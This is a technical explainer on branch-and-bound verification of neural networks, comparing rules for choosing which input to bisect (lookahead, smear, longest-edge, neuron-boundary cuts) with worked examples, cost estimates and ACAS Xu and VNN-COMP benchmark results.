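The fast bound comes from a method by Wong and Kolter. It uses the backward substitution of linear bounds described earlier, but always gives the lower line of an unstable neuron the same slope as its upper line, u/(u − l). Once the neurons' ranges are known, one backward pass gives the bound. The same procedure computes those ranges layer by layer.

The verifier has to recompute those ranges for each half. If it skipped this and kept the parent box's lines, every half would get the same linear function, which reaches its minimum at one corner of the parent. Whichever input the verifier cut, one half would contain that corner and keep the old bound, so all n inputs would get the same score in step 3.

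### Which half should the score count?

BaBSB scores a cut by its worse half because the verifier has to prove the property on both halves. After a cut, the proved lower bound for the whole box is the lower of the two new bounds. Bunel and colleagues mention that researchers in integer programming have instead used the better half or the product of the two bounds.

For the example network f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3, the lower bound at the root is −4.5 and the property is f ≥ −4. The lower lines for the ReLU keep their fixed slopes, because using Wong and Kolter's line would prove the property without a cut.

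| Input to cut | Bounds of the halves | Worse half | Better half | Product of the gains over −4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −4.5 and −1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| x2 | −3.5 and −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x3 | −4.5 and −4 | −4.5 | −4 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |

Scoring by the worse half picks x2 and ends the search after three boxes. Scoring by the better half picks x1, then x1 again, then x2, and needs seven boxes, like the smear rule and the coefficient rule. It matches the coefficient rule because the coefficient score is a prediction of the better half's bound.

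Multiplying the two halves' bounds directly can favor the worse cut. With the threshold at zero, as in the paper, halves that stay open have negative bounds, so bounds of −3 and −3 give a product of 9, while the better bounds of −1 and −1 give 1. Multiplying the gains over the parent's bound, as in the table, avoids this. Setting a small minimum for each gain also helps, because inputs whose worse halves gain nothing can then be ranked by their better halves. With a minimum of 0.01, x1 scores 0.03 and x3 scores 0.005.

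Choosing the cut with the best bound on its worse half is not always right. Suppose the threshold is −4 and the lower bound on a box is −4.5. One cut proves the property on one half and leaves the other at −4.5. Another cut gives −4.4 on both halves. This rule picks the second cut, which leaves two boxes still to prove instead of one and closes only a fifth of the gap.

On parallel hardware, however, it also matters how evenly a split divides the work. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) compares a split whose two parts take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose parts take 150 and 160. Both take 310 seconds in total, but two processors finish the first in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

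### Counting the trial bounds

A search tree with N boxes contains (N − 1)/2 cuts. Lookahead computes 2n trial bounds at each of them, and the root needs one bound of its own. If the verifier keeps the trial bounds of the chosen cut as the bounds of the two new boxes, the total is

1 + n·(N − 1) bounds.

On the example network, n and N are both 3, so lookahead computes seven bounds. The smear rule's tree has seven boxes, so it also needs seven bounds, plus a backward pass for the gradients at each of its three cuts. Lookahead therefore saves almost nothing over the smear rule, even though it finds the best possible tree for this problem, which is less than half the size of the smear rule's. It does clearly better than the longest-edge rule, which needs 17 or 25 boxes and as many bounds.

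A rule without lookahead computes one bound for each of the M boxes it produces. On a network with n inputs, lookahead that produces N boxes computes fewer bounds only if M − 1 > n·(N − 1), which means that the rule without lookahead makes more than n times as many cuts. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, lookahead must reduce the number of cuts more than fivefold, which removes about 2.3 levels from a balanced tree.

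Lookahead saves far too few boxes to be worthwhile on the five-input function 1.5·x1 + |y1| + |y2| + |y3| + |y4|, where the smear rule wastes one cut. With the threshold at −2, lookahead cuts only the y inputs, because cutting x1 leaves the worse half with a bound of −5.5, while cutting any y raises the bounds of both halves to −4.5. Its tree has 31 boxes, against 39 for the smear rule, but it computes 1 + 5 × 30 = 151 bounds, nearly four times as many as the smear rule.

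This arithmetic changes when the trial bounds are much faster than the bounds used for the proof. Suppose a trial bound takes a fraction r of the time of a real one, and the verifier computes a real bound for every box it keeps. The total is then about N·(1 + r·n) real bounds, so lookahead pays if it shrinks the tree by more than 1 + r·n:

| Trial bounds | Shrinkage needed with 5 inputs | Shrinkage needed with 784 inputs |
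|---|---|---|
| as slow as the real bound, reused for the new boxes | 5 | 784 |
| as slow as the real bound, not reused | 6 | 785 |
| a tenth of the time | 1.5 | 79 |
| a hundredth of the time | 1.05 | 8.8 |

### Ten times fewer boxes on ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSB on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using a single processor core and a limit of two hours per property. It settled 185 of them (98.40%) within the first hour. Reluplex settled 79.26% in the full two hours, and BaBSB reached that share about a hundred times faster. But the two programs differ in nearly every respect, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of lookahead.

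The comparison with BaB is much cleaner, because the two methods differ only in how they choose which input to split. On a subset of 20 of the 188 properties, BaBSB visited about a tenth as many boxes as BaB. This figure is rough because it was read from a plot with a logarithmic scale.

Even with lookahead, BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per box, compared with 2.11 for BaB. Computing the trial bounds takes time, so BaBSB's boxes must have been easier to process. A plausible reason is that cutting the right inputs makes neurons stable sooner, which makes the linear programs smaller.

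The trials took so little of BaBSB's time because the bounds it computes after each cut are slow. It discards the trial bounds and runs a linear-programming solver to refine the range of every hidden neuron on both new boxes, then runs the solver again to bound the output. Like the shadow-price verifier, it may solve about 600 linear programs per box.

A trial bound on the same network needs only matrix multiplication. To bound all the hidden neurons, the program multiplies 50-by-50 matrices about ten times for the lower limits and ten times for the upper ones. That is about 2.5 million multiplications, which take a processor core a few milliseconds. Each cut needs ten trials and produces two boxes, so there are five trials per box. At 5 milliseconds each, they add 25 milliseconds to a box that takes 1.81 seconds. This is an estimate from the size of the network, but even if the trials took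 five times as long, they would add only about 7%. Lookahead therefore saves time if it shrinks the tree by more than a few per cent, and here it shrank the tree tenfold.

The same tenfold saving would shrink to twofold in a verifier with fast linear bounds, because each trial bound takes as long as the real one and there are five inputs to try. A twofold speedup is still useful, but it is relative to the longest-edge rule. The smear and coefficient rules also beat that rule on many problems and compute no trial bounds, so lookahead would have to produce less than a fifth as many subproblems as they do to save time. Nothing in the ACAS Xu results suggests that it would.

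A low input dimension doesn't guarantee a good result. Bunel and colleagues also generated 81 test problems, called TwinStream, on small networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons within each layer. BaBSB and BaB did worst on these problems, and a general-purpose mixed-integer programming solver did best. Choosing carefully among the inputs can't help much when cutting any of them has little effect.

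### A good trial bound for a different relaxation

BaBSB chooses a cut using Wong and Kolter's bound, then evaluates the result with a linear program. The linear program uses both lower lines of each unstable neuron, 0 and z, while Wong and Kolter's bound uses one sloping line. The chosen cut may therefore tighten Wong and Kolter's bound by removing an error that the linear program doesn't have.

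Take two inputs in [−1, 1] and the function

f = ReLU(x1) + 0.8·ReLU(x2) − 0.8·ReLU(x2 − ½), with the property f ≥ −0.1

The true minimum is 0. The linear program computes the minimum of ReLU(x1) exactly, as 0, and its bound of −0.2 is loose only because of x2. The trial bound replaces ReLU(x1) with a line of slope ½, which falls to −0.5 at x1 = −1, so it has an error in x1 that the linear program doesn't.

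At the root, a cut in x1 gives trial bounds of −0.4 on both halves, and a cut in x2 gives −0.5 on both, so BaBSB cuts x1. The linear program's bound stays at −0.2 on both halves, and each half now needs a cut in x2. The search takes seven boxes instead of the three it would have taken by cutting x2 first. Lookahead didn't help because it compared the trial bounds correctly, but they didn't show which cut would improve the linear program's bound.

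A cut can even make a trial bound worse. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) shows this for CROWN, a widely used method for linear bounds that chooses its lower lines by the same kind of rule as DPNeurifyFV. Lookahead that scores cuts by the raw trial bounds penalises such a cut for an avoidable loss, so it should use the parent's bound wherever that is higher.

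### Cheaper trials and three-way ties

Boetius and colleagues use lookahead to compute bounds on the probability that a property holds for a random input, rather than to prove that it holds on a whole box. Their program cuts the input region into boxes, then separately adds up the probability of the boxes where the property provably holds and of those where it provably fails. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the remaining boxes, and the program cuts the most probable of these first.

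Their version of BaBSB differs from the original in two ways. The trial bounds come from plain interval arithmetic, while CROWN computes the real bounds. And the score counts the better half:

score of xi = max(higher of the two lower bounds, −(lower of the two upper bounds))

Both changes suit the task. Settling one half reduces the uncertainty at once, even if the other half stays undecided, so it makes sense to measure the better half. The second term is there because a box where the property fails everywhere is as useful as one where it holds everywhere.

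On a network the size of ACAS Xu, interval arithmetic takes about 26,000 multiplications per box, roughly a hundredth of what full linear bounds need. With five inputs, using it to try every cut saves time overall if doing so shrinks the search tree by more than 5%.

In exchange, the trial bounds are much looser. The example network shows what looseness does to the score. Interval arithmetic gives the same bound of −4.5 at the root as the fixed linear lines do, but its bounds on the halves are different:

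| Input to cut | Interval bounds of the halves | Bounds with fixed linear lines |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −4.5 and −1.5 | −4.5 and −1.5 |
| x2 | −3.5 and −4.5 | −3.5 and −3.5 |
| x3 | −4.5 and −4 | −4.5 and −4 |

On the half where x2 is positive, 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 equals x2, but interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gets a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1. Cutting x2 therefore gives a bound of −4.5 on the worse half, the same as cutting either of the other two inputs. The three inputs tie again on every later box until the verifier cuts x2.

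The result now depends entirely on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the lowest index, it cuts x1 forever. If it picks the widest input, it follows the longest-edge rule and needs 17 or 25 boxes. If it compares the better halves, as in the score that Boetius and colleagues use, it needs seven boxes.

Choosing randomly among the tied inputs isn't safe either. If a box is so close to the corner x1 = −1, x3 = −5 that every part of it stays open until x2 is cut, the program has a 1/3 chance of cutting x2 and finishing the box. Otherwise it produces two boxes of the same kind. The number of open boxes grows by a third per round on average, and the search of such a box has a ½ chance of never ending.

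Ties can arise with linear bounds too, when a gain needs two cuts. Let

f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − x1 − x2 + 0.1·x3

on the same box, again with the lower line 0. The first three terms add up to |x1 + x2|. The bound at the root is −2.5 and the true minimum is −0.5. A cut in x1 leaves the half with positive x1 at −2.5, because x1 + x2 still ranges over [−1, 2] there. A cut in x2 does the same, and so does a cut in x3. Only a second cut, in the other of x1 and x2, raises the worse bound, but lookahead of a single step stops before it. The better half does separate them in this case: it scores −1.5 for x1 and x2, and −2 for x3.

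### Mixing in the longest edge

Because of cases like these, plain BaBSB lacks the longest-edge rule's convergence guarantee. Boetius and colleagues prove that their limits on the probability converge to the true value if the bounds and the order of the boxes meet certain conditions and the cutting rule eventually cuts every input with nonzero width, which the longest-edge rule guarantees but BaBSB doesn't.

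They therefore define a hybrid that uses the longest-edge rule on every k-th level of the tree and BaBSB on the others. The hybrid also has the guarantee. They report that plain BaBSB works best in practice and that the hybrid performs about as well, so adding the guarantee seems to reduce performance only slightly.

How useful the guarantee is depends on k. In the worst case above, with interval trials scored by the worse half and ties going to x1, a hybrid with k = 2 alternates between cutting x1 and x3 until x2 is the widest input, on the eighth level. The search takes 35 boxes. With k = 10, the hybrid first cuts x2 on the fortieth level, when about 14 billion boxes are open, so the search ends only in theory. A small k limits the damage from bad lookahead scores, but it also overrides more of the good ones.

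In one of the hard cases, the program failed to reach an answer within 15 minutes whether it used BaBSB, the longest-edge rule, or the hybrid at k = 10. The task was to check a fairness condition, under a realistic distribution of people, for a small network that uses age, years of education and capital gain to predict whether a person has a high salary. Boetius and colleagues suspect that the boundary between the network's two answers is intricate in a region that many people fall into. If so, the program needs many small boxes whatever the order of the cuts.

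### Hundreds of inputs

The number of trials grows with the number of inputs. For a 28-by-28 image, each cut would need 1,568 trial bounds. Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSB on images of this size, using problems that the mixed-integer solver could finish within 100 seconds. BaBSB solved some of them, but far fewer than the solver did. Bunel and colleagues point out that BaBSB is also at a disadvantage in large networks because the inputs are only a small part of the possible splits, which include every unstable neuron.

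In optimisation, trying every candidate before choosing one is called strong branching. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as one of the best rules for keeping the number of branches low, but computationally prohibitive because every decision needs an exhaustive search through the options. They instead train a second network to imitate it.

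This second network is a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph. Here the graph is the network being verified, with one node for each input, each hidden neuron and the output, and with the weights on the edges. The graph neural network passes information forwards and backwards through the layers, as a bound computation does, and then scores each candidate split. It is trained on decisions that strong branching made on easy problems. If its scores turn out to be poor during a proof, the verifier can adjust it as the proof continues.

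On convolutional networks, the imitation needed roughly half as many branches and half as much running time as the best hand-designed rule. Lu and Kumar also report that a model trained on small networks works well on large ones.

ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so trying every cut takes only ten bound computations. A learned method that imitates this search might take as long, because it makes several passes through a graph with 300 hidden neurons. Learned lookahead makes sense when a verifier has thousands of candidate cuts, but bisecting inputs works badly with that many inputs.

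### Cutting only when the solver gives up

A verifier that rarely cuts can spend more time choosing each cut. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, uses a scheme called Split-and-Conquer, described by Wu and colleagues. It first divides the problem into one part per processor and gives each part to a solver with a time limit. Marabou divides a part further only if its solver runs out of time, and then into four pieces, each with a limit 1.5 times longer.

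The first time limit, in seconds, is a tenth of the number of neurons, or 30 seconds for 300 neurons. Attempts that time out are wasted, but when the property holds, they make up less than a quarter of all attempts because each one leads to four new ones.

Marabou has two ways to choose which input to divide. The first is the longest-edge rule, which picks the input with the widest range. The second, from an earlier version of the tool, samples the network repeatedly, which Wu and colleagues say adds considerable overhead. Unlike a trial bound, sampling can't prove anything about either half of the divided region. Both methods do reasonably well on problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

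The break-even formula suggests that computing trial bounds would add almost no time here, since each trial takes a few milliseconds and a solver call takes 30 seconds or more. The potential gain is also large, because Wu and colleagues observed that for many splits, one or both of the parts took about as long to solve as the original problem, or longer.

Iterative propagation is a form of lookahead on neurons. Before the search, it takes each unstable neuron in turn, assumes that it is on (or off), and runs the solver for up to two seconds. If the solver proves that this case contains no counterexample, the neuron can be fixed in the other state for the rest of the proof, which simplifies the problem without adding a branch.

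Trying every cut before choosing one didn't help on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou with input cuts settled 175 of 180 problems with or without this step, and the step raised the total time on the settled problems by 10%, from 53,838 to 59,247 seconds. It did help prove a few more properties of the image networks, where splitting neurons works better than cutting inputs.

The same idea applies to inputs, and it makes trial bounds more useful than the formula suggests. If a trial bound reaches the threshold on one half, the property holds there, and the verifier can remove that half from the box at once, whether or not it chooses that cut. In the example network, the trials at the root prove the property for positive x1, with a bound of −1.5, and for positive x3, with a bound of −4. These two results alone would leave only a quarter of the box to examine, without adding any nodes to the tree.

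Such successes need bounds close to the threshold, so they will be rare on the large boxes near the root and common near the bottom of the tree. The choice of input matters most near the root, but about half of all cuts in a balanced tree are in the last row, so about half of lookahead's running time goes there.

A verifier with fast bounds could try every cut only at the first few levels and use the bound's coefficients to choose cuts below them. With five inputs, trying every cut at the first five levels covers at most 31 choices and needs at most 310 trial bounds, a small share of the work in a search that examines thousands of boxes. However, bounds are loosest on the largest boxes, so ties between candidate cuts are also most likely at these early levels.

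## Why do the reported gains on ACAS Xu differ so much?

Six studies have measured how much a better choice of cut saves on ACAS Xu. The reported savings range from a factor of 1.2 to a best case of 100, and no two studies share both a baseline and a bounding method.

| Study | Rule | Baseline | Bounds | Instances | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | smear score | inputs in sequence | unclear | ACAS Xu, selection unclear | average depth; time | 11% less; 25 times less, perhaps a best case |
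| *ReCIPH* | bound coefficients | "naive or gradient-based" rules | linear relations from the verifier | ACAS Xu and others | subproblems | up to 10 to 100 times fewer |
| Rubies-Royo and colleagues | shadow prices | smear score | linear programs | six properties that both rules proved | nodes | 1.2 times fewer |
| Kern and colleagues | looseness of unstable neurons | probably longest edge | linear bounds with fresh variables | 180, limit 60 seconds | time | 6.6 times less |
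| Koller and colleagues | enclosure gradient | gradient at the centre of the box | zonotopes with input refinement | apparently the 183 that both rules solved | subproblems; time | 14 times fewer; 2.3 times less |
| Bunel and colleagues | lookahead | longest edge | linear programs | 20 of 188 | boxes | about 10 times fewer |

Much of this spread could come from the set-ups rather than from the rules.

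### Weak baselines and loose bounds

On the example network f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3, the best possible search has three boxes. The longest-edge rule needs 25 when ties go to x1, the smear rule needs seven, and a rule that cuts x1, x2 and x3 in turn needs five. The gain from the best search is therefore 8.3, 2.3 or 1.7 times, depending on the baseline. If the inputs come in another order, cutting them in turn takes between three and seven boxes.

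Sequence beats the longest-edge rule here because it can't cut x3 three times in a row. On the scaled ACAS Xu inputs, Sequence is probably the weaker of the two, since it wastes cuts on narrow inputs. The factor of 25 in the table is therefore a gain over a weak baseline. The smallest gain in the table is over the smear rule, which is probably the strongest baseline.

We also can't multiply the smear rule's gain over sequence by the shadow-price rule's gain over smear, because one is measured in running time and the other in node count, and they come from two programs whose bounds have little in common.

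Bounds matter because a cut can only remove looseness that is there. The same three-input example, with the same property f ≥ −4, gives these numbers of boxes under three ways of computing the lower bound:

| Bounds | Longest edge | Smear rule | Best possible search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 49 or 65 | 11 | 5 |
| Fixed lines of slope 0 or 1 | 17 or 25 | 7 | 3 |
| Optimised lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |

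The smear rule beats the longest-edge rule by a factor of 4.5 to 5.9 with the crudest bound and by 2.4 to 3.6 with fixed lines. It gives no gain with optimised lines, because they prove the property before any bisection.

A better bound can also widen the gap between the coefficient rule and the smear rule. On the function 2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x1 − ½) + x2, the smear rule needs three boxes with either the optimised line or a looser lower line of slope 0. The coefficient rule needs five boxes with the looser line, if ties go to x1, but never finishes with the optimised one.

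An experiment could settle the matter for ACAS Xu by running two rules with each of two bounding methods, which makes four combinations. None of the six studies reports all four. Koller and colleagues come closest with three:

- enclosure gradient with input refinement, 620 subproblems on average (652 in a second experiment);
- enclosure gradient without refinement, 1,611;
- local gradient with refinement, 8,581.

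They don't report the local gradient without refinement. Kern and colleagues removed the splitting score and the fresh variables from their program only separately, and Lemesle and colleagues changed PyRAT's bounds for only one splitting rule. So nobody has shown whether a factor of 10 measured with one verifier's bounds would hold in a verifier with tighter bounds.

### Timeouts and false properties

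A search that runs out of time has no final tree size, so averages tend to leave out the hardest instances. Koller and colleagues restrict several of their comparisons to instances that every version solved, because the additional instances would inflate the counts of the version that solved them. This avoids penalizing the better version, but it also excludes the instances where that version helps most.

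The enclosure-gradient rule has two reported averages, 620 and 652 subproblems. If the first covers the 183 instances that both rules solved and the second covers all 185 that the new rule solved, the two additional instances took about 7,000 subproblems in total.

The local-gradient rule ran out of time on both instances. Its largest completed search examined 430,403 subproblems, and its longest took 85.2 seconds. If those were the same run, it handled about 5,000 subproblems per second and would have examined more than half a million on each missing instance within the competition's 116-second limit. Counting half a million for each raises the gain from a factor of 14 to about 21. The true figure would be higher because those searches never finished.

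False properties distort the comparison differently, because the order in which the verifier takes boxes off the stack determines how soon the search ends. For a true property, that order doesn't change the size of the tree.

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect with a program that splits on neurons instead of inputs. They ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with ten minutes per instance, and changed only the search order, not the splits. Depth-first search finished about 120 of the 180 instances, and breadth-first search finished about 90. That difference is larger than the gains reported for most of the rules in the table. It came mainly from false properties, and times on true ones were similar.

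A verifier that first searches for counterexamples by gradient descent removes much of this luck. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 verification competition, does this and then tries linear bounds, including bounds with optimised slopes, without any splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found counterexamples for 38 of the 47 false ACAS Xu instances and proved 54 of the 139 true ones.

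So 92 of the 186 instances need no cut at all in a verifier that starts this way. A rule can make a difference on the other 94, of which 85 are true properties. A median over the whole benchmark would hardly move whichever rule the verifier used, while a total is mostly the work of a few hard instances. In the local-gradient runs, one search accounts for about 27% of all the subproblems, if the average covers 183 instances. (Leaving out the largest tree of each rule changes the gain only from 14 to about 15, so at least this result doesn't hang on one case.)

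### Boxes in batches

Most of the older studies processed boxes one or a few at a time, so their running time grew roughly with the number of boxes. A graphics processor applies the same matrix multiplications to many boxes at once, so a thousand boxes take little longer than one until the batch fills the hardware. Akinwande and colleagues describe this parallel bounding as one reason current verifiers scale to large networks.

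The time then depends more on the number of batches than on the number of boxes. A box can't enter a batch until the verifier has failed on its parent, so a search needs at least one batch for every level of the tree, even if the batches are nearly empty. Three searches show what follows, if the verifier works level by level with batches of up to 1,000:

| Search tree | Boxes | Batches |
|---|---|---|
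| Balanced, 12 levels of cuts | 8,191 | 20 |
| Balanced, 9 levels of cuts | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 cuts in a row, each closing one half | 41 | 21 |

Making the balanced tree eight times smaller only halves the time. The last tree is 200 times smaller than the first but takes one more batch. On a single processor core it would be 200 times faster, and on a graphics processor the two would take about the same time. If the rule that produces the smaller tree also did extra work at each cut, the smaller tree would be slower on the graphics processor.

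This is probably a large part of why Koller and colleagues' running time fell only by a factor of 2.3 when the number of subproblems fell by a factor of 14. Their average time divided by their average number of subproblems is 0.2 milliseconds for the local-gradient rule and 1.3 for the enclosure gradient. Emptier batches, fixed start-up work and the extra computation for the score could each explain some of the difference, but the paper doesn't separate their effects. On the hardest instances, where batches fill up, running time is closer to proportional to the number of subproblems. The longest run fell from 85.2 seconds to 15.1, a factor of 5.6.

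Input refinement reduced the number of subproblems on ACAS Xu but slightly raised the average time. The slowest iteration took 303 milliseconds with refinement and 119 without it, but the longest run dropped from 32.5 seconds to 15.1. Whether refinement appears to help therefore depends on whether one reports the average time or the longest run.

They also ran the same verifier without a graphics processor, one subproblem at a time. It solved 178 of the 186 instances, compared with 185 with the graphics processor. Among the instances that all versions solved, the longest run took 40.1 seconds. Batches of 128 on a laptop's graphics processor cut that to 7.3 seconds, and batches of 1,024 cut it to 6.9. The larger batches helped little, either because the processor was already busy at 128 or because there were rarely a thousand open boxes to fill a batch.

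Parallel bounding also changes how much extra time lookahead takes. With five inputs, trying every cut takes ten trial bounds per box, so a batch of 1,000 holds the trials for 100 boxes. As long as no more than 100 boxes are open, a verifier with fast linear bounds can try every cut in the same number of batches as making one cut per box, because it reuses the chosen cut's trial bounds for the new boxes. In a balanced tree, this holds for the first seven rounds of cuts. After that, trying every cut takes up to five times as many batches.

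### ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in the previous round, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. In 2026 there were thirteen tools, and these are some of their results on the 186 ACAS Xu instances:

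| Tool | Proved (of 139) | Disproved (of 47) | What it splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | inputs, if the team kept its published settings |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | inputs |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | not specified |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | inputs and neurons |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | not specified |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | neurons |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | inputs |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | nothing |

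Koller and colleagues built the verifier CORA, and nnenum comes from Bak's group. Three tools solved everything, whereas in 2024 only α,β-CROWN did among the top five, and the other four solved between 179 and 185. Vibecheck is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Cutting inputs is common among the best tools but not necessary, since nnenum proved all 139 true properties without it. It isn't sufficient either, since Agate, an early prototype, cuts inputs on a graphics processor but proved only 85. (Its zero in the next column comes from a bug in the program that wrote out its counterexamples.) Agate bounds the boxes with plain interval arithmetic, and these looser bounds may explain much of the gap between it and PyRAT, but the two programs differ in too many ways to be sure.

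The competition gives no bonus for speed, so a tool that takes 115 seconds on an instance scores the same as one that takes a tenth of a second. The runtimes in the papers better show how fast tools now verify ACAS Xu. CORA averaged 0.8 seconds per instance on a laptop, or about two and a half minutes for the whole benchmark, for which the competition allows six hours. DPNeurifyFV, on one processor thread, averaged about 0.3 seconds on the 178 instances it settled. Most instances are easy and gain little from a graphics processor.

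So the number of solved instances no longer distinguishes cutting rules. The better of the two rules in CORA solved 185 instances and the weaker one solved 183. The number of boxes still distinguishes them, since it differed by a factor of 14, but the competition doesn't report it.

Tuning is also a problem. Participants choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, which protects benchmarks that draw new instances. But the ACAS Xu networks and properties have been fixed and public for years, so a team can tune its cutting rule, thresholds and switch-over points on the same 186 instances that the organisers will use for scoring. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning among their aims for future rounds.

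### Harder problems with few inputs

Two other benchmarks in the 2026 competition have about as many inputs as ACAS Xu:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters in the network | Instances | Best tool | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 20 | 19 | 7 |

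The cGAN networks generate a camera image of the road ahead from a distance and four noise values, then estimate the distance from that image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the input distance. CORA proved none of these instances, while the best tools proved eight. But these networks have up to 5,000 times as many parameters as the ACAS Xu networks, so a looser or slower bound could explain the gap even if the choice of dimension to bisect made no difference.

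TLLverifybench is hard for the same kind of reason. Without refinement, CORA needed an average of only 118 subproblems but took 18.7 seconds. That is about 0.16 seconds per subproblem, hundreds of times longer than on ACAS Xu. When each subproblem is that slow, total time should closely follow the number of subproblems, but with two inputs a rule has only two dimensions to choose from.

The cersyve benchmark looks like a better test of cutting rules, but it has only six true properties, too few to rank rules whose results vary this much. Its networks are small, and each property concerns a control system's safety certificate over the entire range of states, so the search starts from a very large box. SuperSimple proved none of the six, compared with 54 of 139 on ACAS Xu, so every proof probably needs cuts.

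ReluSplitter may be more useful. It takes an existing verification problem, such as one from ACAS Xu, and rewrites the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The input box stays the same, so the longest-edge rule would make the same cuts, but the bounds get looser, which can change every score that depends on them. Running two rules on the original and rewritten networks would come close to the missing experiment with two rules and two qualities of bound, and the answers to these problems are already known.

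## What if no single coordinate is a good one to cut?

All the rules so far choose among the input coordinates, and sometimes every coordinate is a poor choice. This happens when the output depends on the difference between two inputs. Let

f = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2)

with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and the property f ≥ −0.1. The function equals |x1 − x2|, so its true minimum is 0. As in the running example, the lower line has a fixed slope of 0 or 1, and the verifier takes whichever gives the better bound on the box. If x1 − x2 ranges from a negative l to a positive u, slope 0 gives the lower bound −u and slope 1 gives l. At the root, both are −2.

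No rule gives a reason to cut one input before the other, because both have the same width, smear score, trial bounds and, up to sign, bound coefficient. The verifier therefore cuts them alternately. Two rounds of cuts give four squares with side 1. Two lie entirely on one side or the other of the diagonal x1 = x2, where the neuron is stable, and pass verification. The other two straddle the diagonal, and each is the original problem at half the size.

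A straddling square with side w has the lower bound −w, and halving it gives −w/2 on both halves. The search therefore has to reach straddling squares with side 1/8 and then halve each of them. It ends with 62 final boxes, after examining 123 in all. With a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it needs 126 final boxes. The property f ≥ 0 is also true, but the search for its proof never ends, because some box always straddles the diagonal.

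A single cut along the line x1 = x2 makes the neuron stable on both sides. The function is then linear on each half, so the verifier can prove the property with two final regions for any margin, including zero.

### More pieces per cut

A verifier can split a box in ways other than halving one coordinate and still get boxes. PyRAT picks a coordinate using its influence measure and divides that coordinate's range into k equal parts, where k is a setting. A verifier can also halve m coordinates at once, which turns one box into 2^m boxes.

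A verifier can cut one coordinate into four parts or halve two coordinates together. Either way, it computes four bounds without first bounding the two halves that a single bisection would produce. Bisecting one step at a time takes six bounds if neither half passes after the first cut, four if one half passes, and two if both do. The larger cut therefore saves work only when neither half would have passed. Even then, the verifier might have chosen a better coordinate for the second cut, or a different one in each half, if it had bisected one step at a time.

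The three ways of cutting compare as follows on the diagonal example. A round is one batch of bounds if a batch can hold every open box.

| Way of cutting | Final regions | Regions examined | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate into halves, alternately | 62 | 123 | 10 |
| One coordinate into four parts, alternately | 124 | 165 | 6 |
| Both coordinates into halves | 94 | 125 | 6 |
| Along x1 = x2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

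Cutting into four parts wastes boxes here because it divides areas away from the diagonal that would have passed verification in larger pieces. Halving both coordinates examines about as many boxes as bisection but takes six rounds instead of ten, so it would be faster than bisection on a graphics processor with spare batch capacity.

Cutting several coordinates at once also makes their relative ranking matter less. In the running example f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3, the smear rule takes seven boxes because it ranks x1 above x2. Halving both of these coordinates at once, since they have the highest smear scores, takes five. The best single cut takes three, and halving all three coordinates takes nine. With five inputs, halving all of them creates 32 boxes, and 30 of those are unnecessary if a single input was causing the looseness.

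The position of the cut matters too. If a neuron bends at x = 1/3 in the interval [0, 1], splitting the interval into three equal parts puts a cut exactly on the bend, while repeated bisection never reaches it. Bisection is better for a bend at x = 1/2, which repeated splitting into thirds never reaches. Lemesle and colleagues report no comparison of values of k, so it is unclear which works best on ACAS Xu.

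### Cutting where a neuron bends

The best cut in the diagonal example lies where the input of the unstable neuron is zero. Hjort and Rezine built a verifier, DCut, that makes such cuts. Their example is a network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x) for x and y in [0, 1], and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. If a verifier repeatedly halves the range of x nearest 1, the upper bound there after n cuts is 1 + 1/(2^n + 1), which is always above 1. The true maximum is exactly 1, so the property has no margin and the convergence guarantee for bisection doesn't apply.

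DCut starts from the linear functions of the inputs that bound each neuron from below and above. When the bound on a region is too loose, it scores the unstable neurons by working backwards from the output, using their ranges and weights, and picks the neuron with the highest score. The paper doesn't print the formula. DCut then divides the region into as many as three parts:

- where the neuron's lower function is at least 0, so the neuron is on;
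- where its upper function is at most 0, so the neuron is off;
- where the lower function is below 0 and the upper function above it, so the neuron may still be either.

In the first hidden layer the two functions are equal, so the third part is only the plane dividing the other two. In deeper layers, the third part can be large. If the lower function is negative and the upper one positive throughout the region, the third part is the whole region and the cut achieves nothing. Hjort and Rezine point out that their procedure isn't guaranteed to end.

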